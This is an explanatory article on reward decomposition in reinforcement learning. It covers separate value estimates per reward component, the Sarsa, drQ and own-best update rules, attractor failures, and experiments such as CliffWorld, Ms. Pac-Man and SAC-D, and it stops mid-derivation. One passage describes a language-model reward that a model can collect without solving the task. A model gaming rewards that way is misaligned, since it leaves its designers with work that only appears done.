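# Reward decomposition in reinforcement learning: separate value estimates for each part of the reward

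## Rewards with several parts and the values learned from them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. The reward is a number that the designer assigns to events. Very often it is a sum of several parts, such as a reward for progress, a penalty for damage and a small penalty for energy use. Reward decomposition keeps these parts separate during learning, so that the agent has a forecast for each part and adds the forecasts together only when it has to choose an action. Designers can then examine each part separately and change how much it counts.

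Rewards are usually sums of several parts. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that designers of robot control systems commonly combine task progress with control cost or smoothness of movement. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues give the example of the video game Dota 2, where the reward adds up more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth. Language models are also trained with such sums. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from this training, describes a reward that adds terms for correctness and grounding and subtracts penalties for cost, redundancy and actions.

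### States, actions and values

For a delivery robot in an office building, the *state* is everything about the present that affects what can happen next: the robot's location, its battery level, and whether it is carrying a parcel. In each state the robot chooses an *action*, the world moves to a new state, and the robot receives a reward. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose actions. It may specify one action for each state, or a probability for each possible action.

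The robot tries to maximize the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away counts 81% as much as the same reward now.

The central quantity is the *action value*, which can be written Q(s, a; π). Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, defines it as the expected return from taking action a in state s and following policy π thereafter. The dependence on π is important and easy to overlook. For example, the value of turning left depends on how the agent behaves afterwards.

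Suppose the robot is at a fork with a parcel. It can cross a crowded lobby or climb an empty but steep service ramp. Either takes one step, and a second step takes it through the recipient's door, where the delivery ends the run. It can also park at any point, which ends the run with no further reward. The reward is 20 for a delivery, −10 for a collision and −1 for each unit of battery used. Crossing the lobby uses one unit and has a one-in-five chance of a collision, climbing the ramp uses three units, and the final step uses one. Let π be the policy of always continuing to the door.

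For the lobby, the expected reward of the first step is −1 − 0.2 × 10 = −3. The second step brings 20 − 1 = 19, which the discount reduces to 17.1. The action value is therefore 14.1. (With γ = 0 it would be −3, and the robot would do better to park at the fork and never deliver anything.)

The robot does not know these probabilities and has to learn the value from experience. The standard way is to correct the estimate a little after every step:

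Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the state in which the robot arrives, a′ is the action its policy picks there, and η is the learning rate, a small number. The update moves the old estimate towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for what comes next. Suppose the estimate for the lobby is 0, the estimate at the door is 19, and η is 0.1. A crossing without a collision gives the target −1 + 17.1 = 16.1, and the estimate rises to 1.61. A crossing with a collision gives the target −11 + 17.1 = 6.1. If there are four crossings without a collision for every one with a collision, the average target is 14.1.

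This rule is called Sarsa, after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. As Murphy explains, it converges to the action values of the policy that the agent follows. The agent can use those values to improve its policy. If it switches, in every state, to the action with the highest value, it does at least as well as before. But the improved policy leads to a different future, so the old values no longer describe it, and learning has to alternate between estimating values and improving the policy.

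### One value for each reward component

The environment can also return a *reward vector* instead of a single number, with one entry for each *reward component*: deliveries, damage and energy. Crossing the lobby with a collision yields (0, −1, −1). Damage and energy are entered as negative numbers so that a higher value is always better. The *weights*, here 20, 10 and 1, set how much each component counts toward the total. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a mining operation that digs up several minerals. Each component is the number of kilos of one mineral, and the weights are the day's prices. Only the ratios between the weights affect which action is chosen, since doubling all the weights doubles every total and leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged.

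A *component value* Qᵢ(s, a; π) is the expected discounted total of component i after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. The *combined value* is the weighted sum of the component values. It equals the ordinary action value, and the proof is short:

Q(s, a; π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ (Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ,ₜ) ]

= E[ Σᵢ wᵢ (Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ,ₜ) ]

= Σᵢ wᵢ E[ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ,ₜ ]

= Σᵢ wᵢ Qᵢ(s, a; π)

In the first line, the reward at each step is a weighted sum. The second line adds up the same terms by component instead of by step. The third uses the linearity of expectation, the fact that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) prove the result as a theorem in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* and build a family of learning methods on it.

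For the lobby, the component values are 0.9 for deliveries (one delivery, one step away), −0.2 for damage, and −1 − 0.9 = −1.9 for energy. The weighted sum is 18 − 2 − 1.9 = 14.1, as before.

The identity requires only that the components be combined linearly and share one discount. The components need not be independent, so the averages still add up even if a collision delays a delivery. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that each component can also be a non-linear function of the situation. For example, damage could grow with the square of the impact speed.

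The decomposition requires every component value to refer to the same policy, because the derivation takes all its averages over the same set of possible futures, the ones that π produces. Suppose we instead compute the energy value by assuming that the robot, once through the lobby, does whatever saves the most battery, which is to park. The energy value becomes −1 instead of −1.9, while the delivery value still assumes that the robot goes on to the door. The weighted sum is now 18 − 2 − 1 = 15, but no policy achieves 15. Going on yields 14.1 and parking yields −3. The sum is too high because it combines the reward for delivering with the battery saved by parking, and the robot cannot do both.

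*Same-policy values* are component values that all refer to the same policy. *Own-best values* each assume that the agent's future behaviour will be the best for that component alone. Papers use both kinds, often under similar names, but the weighted sum of the component values exactly equals the value of the total reward only for same-policy values.

Learning same-policy values requires little change to the ordinary method. The robot applies the one-step update to each component separately, using that component's reward and estimates but the same next action a′ for all of them. The weighted sum of the three updates is the ordinary update. So if the estimates are stored in a table and their weighted sum starts equal to the total estimate, a robot that learns three values and adds them with these weights will make the same choices as one that learns only the total. Roijers and colleagues report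 that most work on learning with known weights makes only this change, with the agent learning a vector of values and applying the weights only when choosing an action.

One argument in that literature for decomposing the reward, even if the choices come out the same, is that the parts may be easier to learn than the whole, since the estimator for each component can ignore whatever is irrelevant to that component. *SLAC* (2025), a method for training real robots, uses a version of this idea by hiding from each reward term's value estimate the action dimensions that have no bearing on that term. However, a fact can be irrelevant to a component's reward and still matter to its value. For example, the address on a parcel doesn't affect how much battery the robot uses per metre of corridor, but it does affect where the policy will send the robot next, and so how much battery the robot will use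 from then on.

### What a single value leaves out

The usual alternative is *scalarised training*, in which the designer adds the weighted components into one reward before learning begins and the agent learns one value. For the robot at the fork, that value is 14.1 for both the lobby and the ramp.

| Action | Deliveries | Damage | Energy | Combined value, damage weight 10 | Combined value, damage weight 20 |
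|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 0.9 | −0.2 | −1.9 | 14.1 | 12.1 |
| Ramp | 0.9 | 0 | −3.9 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Both actions have a value of 14.1, but one has a one-in-five chance of a collision and the other uses two extra units of battery to avoid it. Whoever runs the building would presumably want to know which they are getting, and they can't find out from these values alone.

Suppose next that a collision in the lobby turns out to be worse than expected, so the designer raises the damage weight from 10 to 20. The new totals can be calculated directly from the component values, and the ramp now has the highest total. These totals still assume that the robot follows π afterwards, though π may no longer be the right policy under the new weights. Scalarised training gives only the old total of 14.1, which infinitely many combinations of deliveries, damage and energy could produce, so the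 new total can't be calculated from it. The designer has to change the reward and train again. A log of past experience helps only if it recorded the components separately.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a household robot to show how a single value also makes decisions harder to explain. The robot has smashed a vase, and its owner asks why it did not swerve. With a single value, the owner can learn only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. Separate values could show that swerving would have reduced the chance of breaking the vase to almost zero but raised the chance of running into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner may then object that the robot overestimated the danger to the dog, an error in a component value that calls for better learning. Or perhaps the estimate was right but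 so small a risk of a bump was worth taking, in which case the weights should change. The owner could not distinguish between these errors from the single value.

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number. If that is right, a vector of rewards seems unnecessary. Roijers and colleagues answer that problems can still have several objectives under the hypothesis, which implies that they can always be converted into problems with one objective. To convert them, somebody must first choose a function that turns the vector of values into a single number, and then find a single reward whose expected return equals that number.

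For a weighted sum, the identity above guarantees the second step. The reply therefore holds if the designer knows the weights, will never change them and does not want to inspect the separate value estimates, because scalarised training then aims at exactly the same behaviour and is simpler. But the first step can fail, since the designer may not know the weights in advance or, as Hayes and colleagues stress, may change their mind about them later.

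Learning separate values does not fix a badly chosen sum of rewards. In the language-model reward from *What Broke & Why*, each behavioural term adds reward whether or not the answer is correct, so the model can collect reward from these terms without solving the task. Learning a value for each term would make this easier to notice, but the model would have the same incentive to do it because the combined value would be the same.

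### Neighbouring problems and origins

Several other lines of research also split up rewards or values. Work on teams divides value among agents. *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement* (2025), for example, approximates the value of a whole system from local values, one for each agent. The delivery robot, by contrast, is a single agent with several concerns. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides a task into stages, such as fetching the parcel and then carrying it. Juozapaitis and colleagues regard this as complementary to reward decomposition, since each stage can have a reward with several components. Work on credit assignment tries to identify which earlier step earned a delayed reward. Reward decomposition relies on the ordinary update for this and assumes that each reward arrives labelled with its component.

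The idea has more than one origin. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits decision processes with vector rewards to White and Kim in 1980. In the 1990s, researchers began to build agents out of modules that each learned separate values for one goal. The agent then needed a way to choose a single action. In W-learning, which Humphrys proposed in 1996, the agent follows the module that would lose the most if its recommendation were ignored. Karlsson's 1997 method instead summed the modules' values with equal weights.

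In 2003, as Roijers and colleagues recount, Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars identified the weakness of letting modules compete for control. Because the winning module always takes its own highest-valued action, the agent can never take an action that is a good compromise for all modules but the highest-valued for none. In Russell and Zimdars's own design, Q-decomposition, each module reports a value for every available action, and a central arbitrator takes the action with the highest sum. How well that works depends on what future behaviour each module's values assume.

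Multi-objective reinforcement learning developed alongside this work but focused more on weights that are unknown or that change. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the modular approach into deep learning, where neural networks replace tables, through systems such as the Hybrid Reward Architecture of 2017. At first, the approach appealed mainly because it could speed up learning. Juozapaitis and colleagues used the component values to explain an agent's choices, and found that some earlier methods produced values poorly suited to this because they did not describe what the agent would go on to do.

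## Which future each component value should assume

The one-step update moves each component value towards the target r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′). The environment provides the component's reward r_c and the next state s′, but the designer sets the rule for choosing the action a′. This rule determines which future the value assumes, because the estimate at s′ is learned with the same rule, as are the estimates at later states until the end of the run.

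The most direct choice is to assume the action the agent actually takes next, as Sarsa does. Russell and Zimdars (2003) showed in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that their modular agent reaches an optimal policy if every module learns this way. Sprague and Ballard proposed a method the same year because policies optimised separately may not perform well once merged. In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) describe the two methods as equivalent.

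The components can instead use *Q-learning*, a close relative of Sarsa. In ordinary Q-learning, a′ is the action with the highest estimated value in s′, even if the agent does something else there. The agent can therefore learn the values of the best policy while trying other actions to gather experience. If every component runs Q-learning separately, each uses its own a′, the action that is best for that component, and the results are own-best values. Russell and Zimdars found that this leads to suboptimal behaviour for the agent as a whole. The basic form of the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) still uses own-best values because they can make learning faster.

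*Decomposed reward Q-learning*, or drQ, instead picks the next action with the highest combined value and uses it for every component. Kok and Vlassis developed this rule for teams of cooperating agents in *Sparse Cooperative Q-learning*, and Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted it by replacing the agents with reward components. Finally, the designer can average over all the actions available in s′, as if the agent would act at random from then on.

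One loop covers all four:

```
set Q_c(s, a) = 0 for every component c, state s and action a
observe the state s and choose an action a
repeat
    take action a; observe s′ and the reward r_c for every c
    a_next = the action b with the highest Σ_c w_c Q_c(s′, b),
             or, now and then, a random action
    a_sum  = the action b with the highest Σ_c w_c Q_c(s′, b)
    for every component c
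        future_c = one of
            Q_c(s′, a_next)               (local Sarsa)
            max over b of Q_c(s′, b)      (own-best)
            Q_c(s′, a_sum)                (drQ)
            mean over b of Q_c(s′, b)     (random policy)
        if s′ ends the run, future_c = 0
    for every component c
        Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + η [ r_c + γ future_c − Q_c(s, a) ]
    s ← s′;  a ← a_next
```

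The methods choose actions in the same way and differ in a single line. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2022) proves convergence for a broad family of such algorithms and requires all components to share their learning rates and discount. Otherwise the weighted sum of the component updates would not be an update of the total.

Only the own-best rule allows different components' values to be based on different future actions. The other three rules produce same-policy values, so their weighted sums are exact, but each rule evaluates a different policy. Sarsa's values are for the policy the agent follows during training, including its random actions. The drQ values are for the policy the agent will follow once it stops exploring, and the random-policy values are for a policy that nobody intends to use.

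A component value can also assume the most punishing future within reach. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* describes MaxPain, a method that estimates rewards and punishments separately and uses the lowest-valued next action in the punishment estimate. Predictions of punishment then spread more sharply to earlier states.

### Two goals, only one obtainable

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) compares the last three rules in the loop, under the names egocentric (own-best), empathic (best for the sum) and agnostic (random). A very small example from the paper shows what can go wrong with own-best values. The agent can take goal 1 or goal 2, either of which ends the run, or stay put for no reward and choose again. Let each goal be worth 1, both weights be 1, and γ be 0.9.

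Taking either goal has a component value of 1 for that goal and 0 for the other, so its combined value is 1. If the agent waits, the own-best estimate for goal 1 assumes it will take goal 1 on the next step, which is worth 0.9, and the estimate for goal 2 assumes it will take goal 2 on that step, also worth 0.9. These values add up to 1.8, so the agent waits. On the next step it is in the same state with the same estimates, so it waits again and never collects either reward.

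With drQ, both components have to use the same next action. If that action is taking goal 1, waiting is worth 0.9 for goal 1 and 0 for goal 2. The total of 0.9 is less than the 1 from taking a goal immediately, so the agent doesn't wait.

| Future assumed after waiting | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Combined value of waiting | Value of taking a goal | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each component | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | Waits forever |
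| Best for the sum (drQ) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | Takes a goal |
| Actual, with a random action one time in ten (Sarsa) | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 1 | Takes a goal |
| Random | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 1 | Takes a goal |

(The drQ and Sarsa rows suppose that the agent breaks the tie between the goals in favour of goal 1.)

The error always goes in the same direction. With non-negative weights,

Σ_c w_c max_b Q_c(s′, b) ≥ max_b Σ_c w_c Q_c(s′, b)

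because the left side may choose a different action for every component and the right side has to choose one for all of them. The two sides are equal when a single action is best for every component. So own-best values are too high where the components disagree about what to do, now or later, and an agent that goes by these values will prefer to keep such disagreements open.

Laroche and colleagues call a state an *attractor* if waiting there looks better than any real action. They compare the agent with Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies between food and water because it cannot decide which to have first. A tie-breaking rule would help the donkey but not the agent in the example, which ranks waiting strictly above pursuing either goal.

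This problem can also occur when the goals don't exclude each other. In another example from the same paper, the agent stands against a wall with three fruits around it, each two steps away, to the north, east and west. A step towards one fruit is a step away from the other two. Under own-best values, such a step scores γ + 2γ³, and bumping into the wall to the south scores 3γ². With γ = 0.9 these come to 2.36 and 2.43, so the agent walks into the wall indefinitely, although it could eat all three fruits. If nothing blocks the paths between the fruits, collecting them one after another is worth about 1.88 at the start, and wasting a step first lowers this to 1.69. The estimate for the wall is too high because it assumes the agent will reach all three fruits at the same moment.

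The agent chooses the wall for any γ above one half. With a smaller γ, the nearest fruit dominates the sum, so the agent goes to get it. Laroche and colleagues prove more generally that a state cannot be an attractor if the agent can undo every action with another, no reward is negative, and γ is at most 1/(number of actions − 1), which is a third for an agent that moves in four directions. They also show that attractors cannot occur if, for every component, no action is worse than losing a turn. Navigation does not meet this condition, but some scheduling problems do, because work on one job does not undo another. An agent without attractors keeps making progress, but may still do so in a poor order.

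### What the drQ theorem proves

The usual convergence proof for Q-learning relies on the update being a *contraction*. For any two tables of values, the largest difference between the update targets computed from them is at most γ times the largest difference between the tables. This bound holds because the highest value in a state cannot change by more than the largest change in any single entry. Repeated updates therefore shrink the error, and the correct table is the only one they leave unchanged.

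The same argument applies to drQ's combined value, because a weighted sum of drQ updates is an ordinary Q-learning update. Laroche and colleagues prove that the combined value drQ settles on is optimal, provided that every component's estimate can use the full state.

The update is not a contraction on the components, because two nearly identical tables can have very different targets. Suppose that in s′ going left has component values of 10 and 0, going right has values of 0 and 10.1, and both weights equal 1. The best action for the sum is right, so the first component's future is worth 0. If the 10.1 drops to 9.9, the best action becomes left, and the first component's future is worth 10. With γ = 0.9, a change of 0.2 in one entry has changed another component's target by 9, while the combined value of the best action has only fallen from 10.1 to 10.

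Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that every component value nonetheless converges, with probability one, to its correct value under the optimal policy. The theorem covers values stored in a table and assumes the standard conditions for Q-learning. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. They show that a contraction does exist after a finite number of updates. Intuitively, the total values become accurate first. Once their errors are smaller than half the gap between the best action and the next best, the agent's choice of best action stops changing, and each component then only has to learn the value of a fixed policy.

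The last step requires a gap between the best total and the second best. If two actions tie exactly for the best total, there is more than one optimal policy, and the correct component values depend on which one the agent follows. This happened to the delivery robot at its fork when the damage weight was 10, since the lobby and the ramp both had a value of 14.1. Small errors can then keep switching the robot's choice between the two. The total is unaffected, but the damage and energy estimates one step earlier can drift between those for the lobby and those for the ramp. The separate values may therefore be unreliable wherever the totals are very close.

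Fatemi and Tavakoli, whose algorithms also use the action that is best for the sum, write that a single channel's value does not represent the expected return from that channel's rewards and becomes meaningful only when added to the others. They are right that such a value does not solve the component's own optimality equation, and during learning it can mix the consequences of several policies that the agent has since abandoned. But when the components are combined by a plain weighted sum and their values are stored in a table, the theorem shows that each value converges to the expected return from that component if the agent keeps taking the action that is best for the sum. Their remark better fits the wider family of algorithms they study, in which each channel may store its values on a transformed scale, such as a logarithmic one.

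Sarsa's component values also have a definite meaning, but they include the effects of exploration. Near a cliff, they include the chance that the agent steps off the edge while exploring, even though it will not explore once it is in use. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that simply exploring less does not solve this, because the agent then seldom tries the actions it does not prefer and learns little about their values. They therefore recommend drQ for comparing actions. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) has since applied drQ to robotics. A separate network for each component scores every pixel of an image as a place to act, and the robot chooses the pixel with the highest sum. The learning targets for all the networks use the highest-sum pixel in the next image as the next action.

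### CliffWorld and Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues compared own-best values, Sarsa values and drQ values in CliffWorld, a grid small enough for them to compute the correct component values exactly. Some cells hold gold worth 10, and there are two treasures, worth 1 and 15. Falling off a cliff gives a reward of -10, and there is a monster to avoid. The run ends when the agent falls off a cliff, meets the monster or reaches a treasure. The best policy goes around and along the cliffs to the larger treasure. All three learners used the same simple networks, one for each type of reward, and a discount of 0.99.

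In results averaged over five training runs, the drQ and Sarsa versions learned the best policy, and their component values became almost equal to the true ones. The own-best version, which the paper calls HRA, failed to learn that policy, and its values stayed far from the true ones. In the cell directly below the treasure, where the agent should go up, it kept moving right into a wall until time ran out.

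In the stay-put example, going up ends the run, so the gold estimate for it is zero. After any other action, the agent could still fetch the gold among the cliffs, and the own-best gold estimate assumes that it will. The treasure estimate assumes instead that the agent will come straight back for the treasure, and with a discount of 0.99, a wasted step lowers that estimate by only one per cent. The sum for these actions therefore includes both rewards, so the agent stays by the treasure without taking it.

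In Lunar Lander, a simulated rocket has to land using three engines. A safe landing earns 100 points and a crash loses 100. Using fuel incurs a penalty, and *shaping rewards* guide the learner to approach the pad, stay upright and slow, and touch the ground with its legs. Here too, the drQ and Sarsa agents learned to land consistently. The own-best agent got steadily worse and came to prefer crashing, by toppling over or flying out of the frame. Before one crash, its component values favoured doing nothing over firing the main engine, mainly because doing nothing avoided the penalties for fuel, speed and instability.

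Own-best values are bound to handle fuel badly in a task like this. The fuel estimate can be calculated as if the engines will never fire again, and the landing estimate as if they will fire whenever necessary. The sum then leaves out the fuel needed to land safely. Still, Lunar Lander is weaker evidence than CliffWorld, because the correct component values were not available for comparison and the optimiser may have caused some of the damage. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that it had pushed some of the own-best penalty estimates above zero, even though a penalty cannot be positive.

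### Why a less accurate future can be easier to learn

The argument for own-best values, despite these failures, is that the right value may be too complicated to learn. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues note that an agent needs its values only to rank actions. Very different values can produce the same ranking, and some are much easier to learn than others. The researchers therefore look for values that are easy to learn and lead to good, though usually not optimal, behaviour.

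Suppose an agent has to gather five fruits from a grid, with one reward component for each fruit. Under the policy that is best for the sum, the value of the fruit in the corner depends on when the agent gets there, which depends on where the other four are. Splitting the reward has not simplified anything, because each component value still depends on the whole route. The own-best value of the same fruit assumes that the agent goes straight to it, so it is a power of γ that depends only on the distance to that fruit. A random-policy value does not depend on the other fruits either, because their positions do not affect a random walk. Both kinds of value are easy to learn because the future they assume does not depend on the other components.

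Laroche and colleagues tested how much this matters without trial and error. They computed exact values for 1,000 random situations on a 5 × 5 grid with five fruits, then trained networks of the same size to reproduce them. The target was either the number of steps on the shortest route through all the fruits, the optimal discounted return, or the sum of the own-best values. The first two require searching through the 120 possible orders of the fruits. An agent with perfect knowledge does far better with either of these than with the own-best sum. But for networks trained on only 1,000 examples, the shortest route was the hardest target to learn from, followed by the optimal return and then the own-best sum. Training the network on the five own-best values separately helped further. Performance fell sharply when γ came close to 1, which is where attractors appear.

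The two kinds of estimate also differ in how much of the state they need as input. An own-best estimate can converge from a reduced description of the state, such as the agent's position and one fruit, as long as that description is enough to predict what happens next in it, though the resulting values may be misleading. The drQ rule has the right target but no guarantee of converging on the same inputs, because the action that is best for the sum depends on things the reduced description leaves out. Laroche and colleagues report that drQ always converged in their own experiments.

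### Results with fruits and ghosts

Van Seijen and colleagues first tried their method, HRA, on a 10 × 10 grid with ten possible fruit locations, five of which held a fruit in each run. Eating a fruit earned a reward of 1, and a run ended when the fruits were gone or after 300 steps. They compared HRA with DQN, the standard method for Q-learning with a deep network. Both used the same network, with ten groups of outputs, one for each location. DQN trained only the sum of the groups, while HRA trained each group on its own reward. HRA learned clearly better. It improved further when each group received only the agent's position and its own fruit as input, but the same restriction made DQN worse. DQN's decline makes sense if the optimal value of the whole task depends on combinations of fruits, which the restricted network cannot represent.

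Van Seijen and colleagues ran HRA with own-best values and with random-policy values, tuning the discount and step size for each, and random-policy values surprisingly worked better. These are same-policy values, so they add up correctly and produce no attractors. An agent that always takes the action with the highest random-policy value is guaranteed only to do at least as well as a random agent, but in mazes and grids these values ranked actions quite well, because a random walk that starts nearer to a fruit tends to find it sooner.

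Van Seijen and colleagues then tested HRA on Ms. Pac-Man, an Atari game in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts, and on which earlier methods had done poorly. HRA gave every pellet, fruit and ghost its own component. It learned the value of getting to each location on the map and multiplied this by the worth of the object there. In the end it had nearly 1,800 of these value functions, each covering about a thousand states, whereas the full game has around 10⁷⁷ states. The table gives final scores for games begun at the usual start and for games begun at random points taken from human play. A3C is a standard deep learning method, which they also ran with the same separated images of objects that HRA received.

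| Player | Usual start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| A3C with object images | 2,423 | 589 |
| Best earlier result | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |

HRA trained on about 150 million frames and A3C on 800 million. The object images alone cannot explain the gap, since A3C scored about the same with ordinary pixels. But HRA's designers also helped it considerably by adding a penalty of 1,000 for touching a ghost, rescaling the sum of the point-scoring values before adding the ghosts with their own weights, and building in two special kinds of exploration. A further version reached the maximum score of 999,990 by memorising the moves that had completed each level, so its score is weak evidence about reward decomposition. The comparison with A3C therefore shows the combined effect of separate values and knowledge of the game. It is also not evidence for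 own-best values, because, as Laroche and colleagues note, this program too used random-policy values.

The clearest comparison of the three rules comes from Laroche and colleagues' maze game, Pac-Boy. The maze has 76 positions, up to 75 fruits, and two ghosts that move at random. Each fruit gives a reward of 1, and each contact with a ghost gives −10. The full game has about 10²⁸ states, but the researchers used a table of 76 states for each fruit and 5,776 for each ghost.

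With γ = 0.9, the own-best agent walked to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came near. It dodged the ghost perfectly but scored barely better than a simple linear learner. The same method was near-optimal with γ = 0.4, because going to the closest fruit is a good strategy in this maze. The agent that used the action best for the sum was also near-optimal, with γ = 0.9, though it had some trouble with the last fruits. The own-best agent with γ = 0.4 learned slightly faster and finished its games about 20 turns sooner. The random-policy agent came fairly close but rarely ate everything. It avoided fruits near ghosts, because moving at random near a ghost often means running into it. For the same reason, random-policy values make a narrow bridge look deadly. A random walker gets across a three-step bridge only one time in 27 if forward, left and right are equally likely.

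A low discount factor can shrink distant rewards so much that noise hides them. At γ = 0.4, a delay of ten steps reduces a reward to about one ten-thousandth of its size, compared with about a third at γ = 0.9. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, the own-best agent could no longer detect distant fruits. The agent that used the best action for the sum did better, even when its noise had a hundred times the variance.

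### Agents with several needs

People have also given reasons other than learning speed for using separate learners. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that must keep four internal quantities, comparable to water or blood sugar, at a set level. All four run down over time, and the agent restores them by moving around a grid in which each resource is most plentiful in a different place. One version of the agent had a single network and a single reward. The other had four Q-learners, one for each need, and chose actions by adding up their own-best values. Both versions received the same inputs and had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, so neither smaller inputs nor a larger network can account for the results.

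The single network needed a long initial period of random actions to do well, while the modular agent did as well or better with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module benefits from the exploration the others cause, because while the agent is satisfying its thirst, the food learner learns from places it would never have led the agent to. Halfway through training, they also fixed one need at a level neither agent had encountered. The single network lost control of the other three needs and did not clearly recover, but the modular agent kept them under control. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) found the same kind of exploration and robustness in a later and larger set of simulations, and found that modular agents coped well as the number of needs grew.

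But the 2022 experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the split. The single agent's reward depends on the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the four deviations, while each module's reward depends on the square of one deviation. The four module rewards don't add up to the single reward, so the two agents were pursuing somewhat different totals. Dulberg and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0.5 because it suited the single network best, but a value that low also makes attractors much less of a danger. We don't know whether the modular agent would have done as well at 0.9. The experiment also didn't test drQ, which would have kept the separate learners and removed the inconsistency. Under drQ the food learner would still see the places to which thirst takes the agent, so some of the benefit for exploration might well survive.

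### When the speed is worth the lost optimality

Own-best values are a reasonable choice when the components seldom compete and the agent can manage with a short horizon. Collecting scattered objects is the typical case, since a detour for one object rarely makes the agent lose the others for good. Own-best values are easier to justify when the full state is too large to learn the optimal value accurately, as in Ms. Pac-Man, because a poor approximation of the optimal value may produce worse behaviour than an accurate estimate of the own-best values. Random-policy values suit similar tasks and allow a longer horizon, as long as a few wrong moves are not fatal.

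They are a poor choice when taking one reward ends the chance of another, or when improving one component means giving up some of another, as landing a craft uses fuel. Most rewards that designers write for robots, which weigh progress against damage and energy use, are of this second type. A designer who wants easier learning there can keep same-policy values and simplify the inputs instead, as *SLAC* does by hiding irrelevant action dimensions from each estimate.

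Simpkins and Isbell avoid the problem without adding the modules' values. Instead, a separate learner chooses which module the agent follows in each state, and is rewarded for the agent's overall success. The method performed equally well whether the modules learned by Sarsa or by Q-learning. But because the agent follows one module at a time, it again cannot choose a compromise action unless that action has the highest value in some module.

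A designer who has already trained an agent on own-best values can check them by comparing the agent's predicted combined value with the return it then collects. The waiting agent predicts 1.8 on every step and collects nothing. A large, persistent gap means that the component values do not predict what the agent will do, so they are unsuitable for explaining its choices or estimating how much return a change in the weights would lose. The agent may still be behaving well, because inflated values can rank the actions correctly.

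## Training component values in neural networks

The convergence results for Sarsa and drQ apply to values stored in a table, where correcting one entry does not change the others. In a neural network the estimates share parameters, so an update that improves the damage estimate can make the energy estimate worse. Many robots also have continuous actions, such as the torque on each joint, and an agent cannot compare the combined values of infinitely many torques.

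*Actor-critic* learning avoids that comparison by training two networks, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that learns to predict their returns under the actor's current policy. The actor shifts towards actions with higher predicted returns. Because the critic evaluates only the actor's policy, splitting it by reward component gives values that all refer to that same policy.

### SAC-D

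MacGlashan and colleagues describe a method that works for a broad class of critics. The designer gives the critic one output per reward component, trains each output with the usual update on that component's reward, and uses the weighted sum of the outputs to improve the actor. They apply the method to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control, and call the result SAC-D. SAC gives the agent an *entropy bonus* for acting unpredictably, which keeps the policy from settling too early on one way of behaving. SAC-D treats this bonus as another reward component with its own output, so the other outputs don't include it.

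SAC keeps two critics, for reasons explained below, and a slowly changing copy of each, called a target network. One round of SAC-D goes as follows:

```
draw (s, a, r_1 … r_m, s′) from stored experience
a′ = an action drawn from the current policy in s′
r_(m+1) = −γ α log π(a′ | s′)                     (entropy bonus)
k = the target network with the lower Σ_i w_i Q_i(s′, a′)
for every component i, including entropy
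    y_i = r_i + γ Q_i(s′, a′), as estimated by target network k
    move Q_i(s, a) towards y_i in both critics
u = an action drawn from the current policy in s
adjust the policy to raise Σ_i w_i Q_i(s, u) − α log π(u | s),
    using the critic with the lower sum
move each target network slightly towards its critic
```

Here α sets the size of the entropy bonus. The published algorithm omits the bonus's minus sign, but the accompanying description of SAC includes it. The stored action a may come from an older policy, but a′ comes from the current one, and every component uses the same a′. The values therefore reflect the agent's current policy, including its randomness.

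SAC has two critics because an actor that seeks out high estimates will also seek out estimates that are too high by mistake. Taking the lower of two estimates counteracts this. The obvious extension to several components is to take the lower estimate for each one, but this overcorrects. Suppose one critic predicts 10 for progress and −4 for energy, a total of 6, and the other predicts 8 and −1, a total of 7. The component-wise minimum is 8 and −4, a total of 4, which neither critic predicted. In general,

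Σ_i w_i min_k Q_i,k ≤ min_k Σ_i w_i Q_i,k

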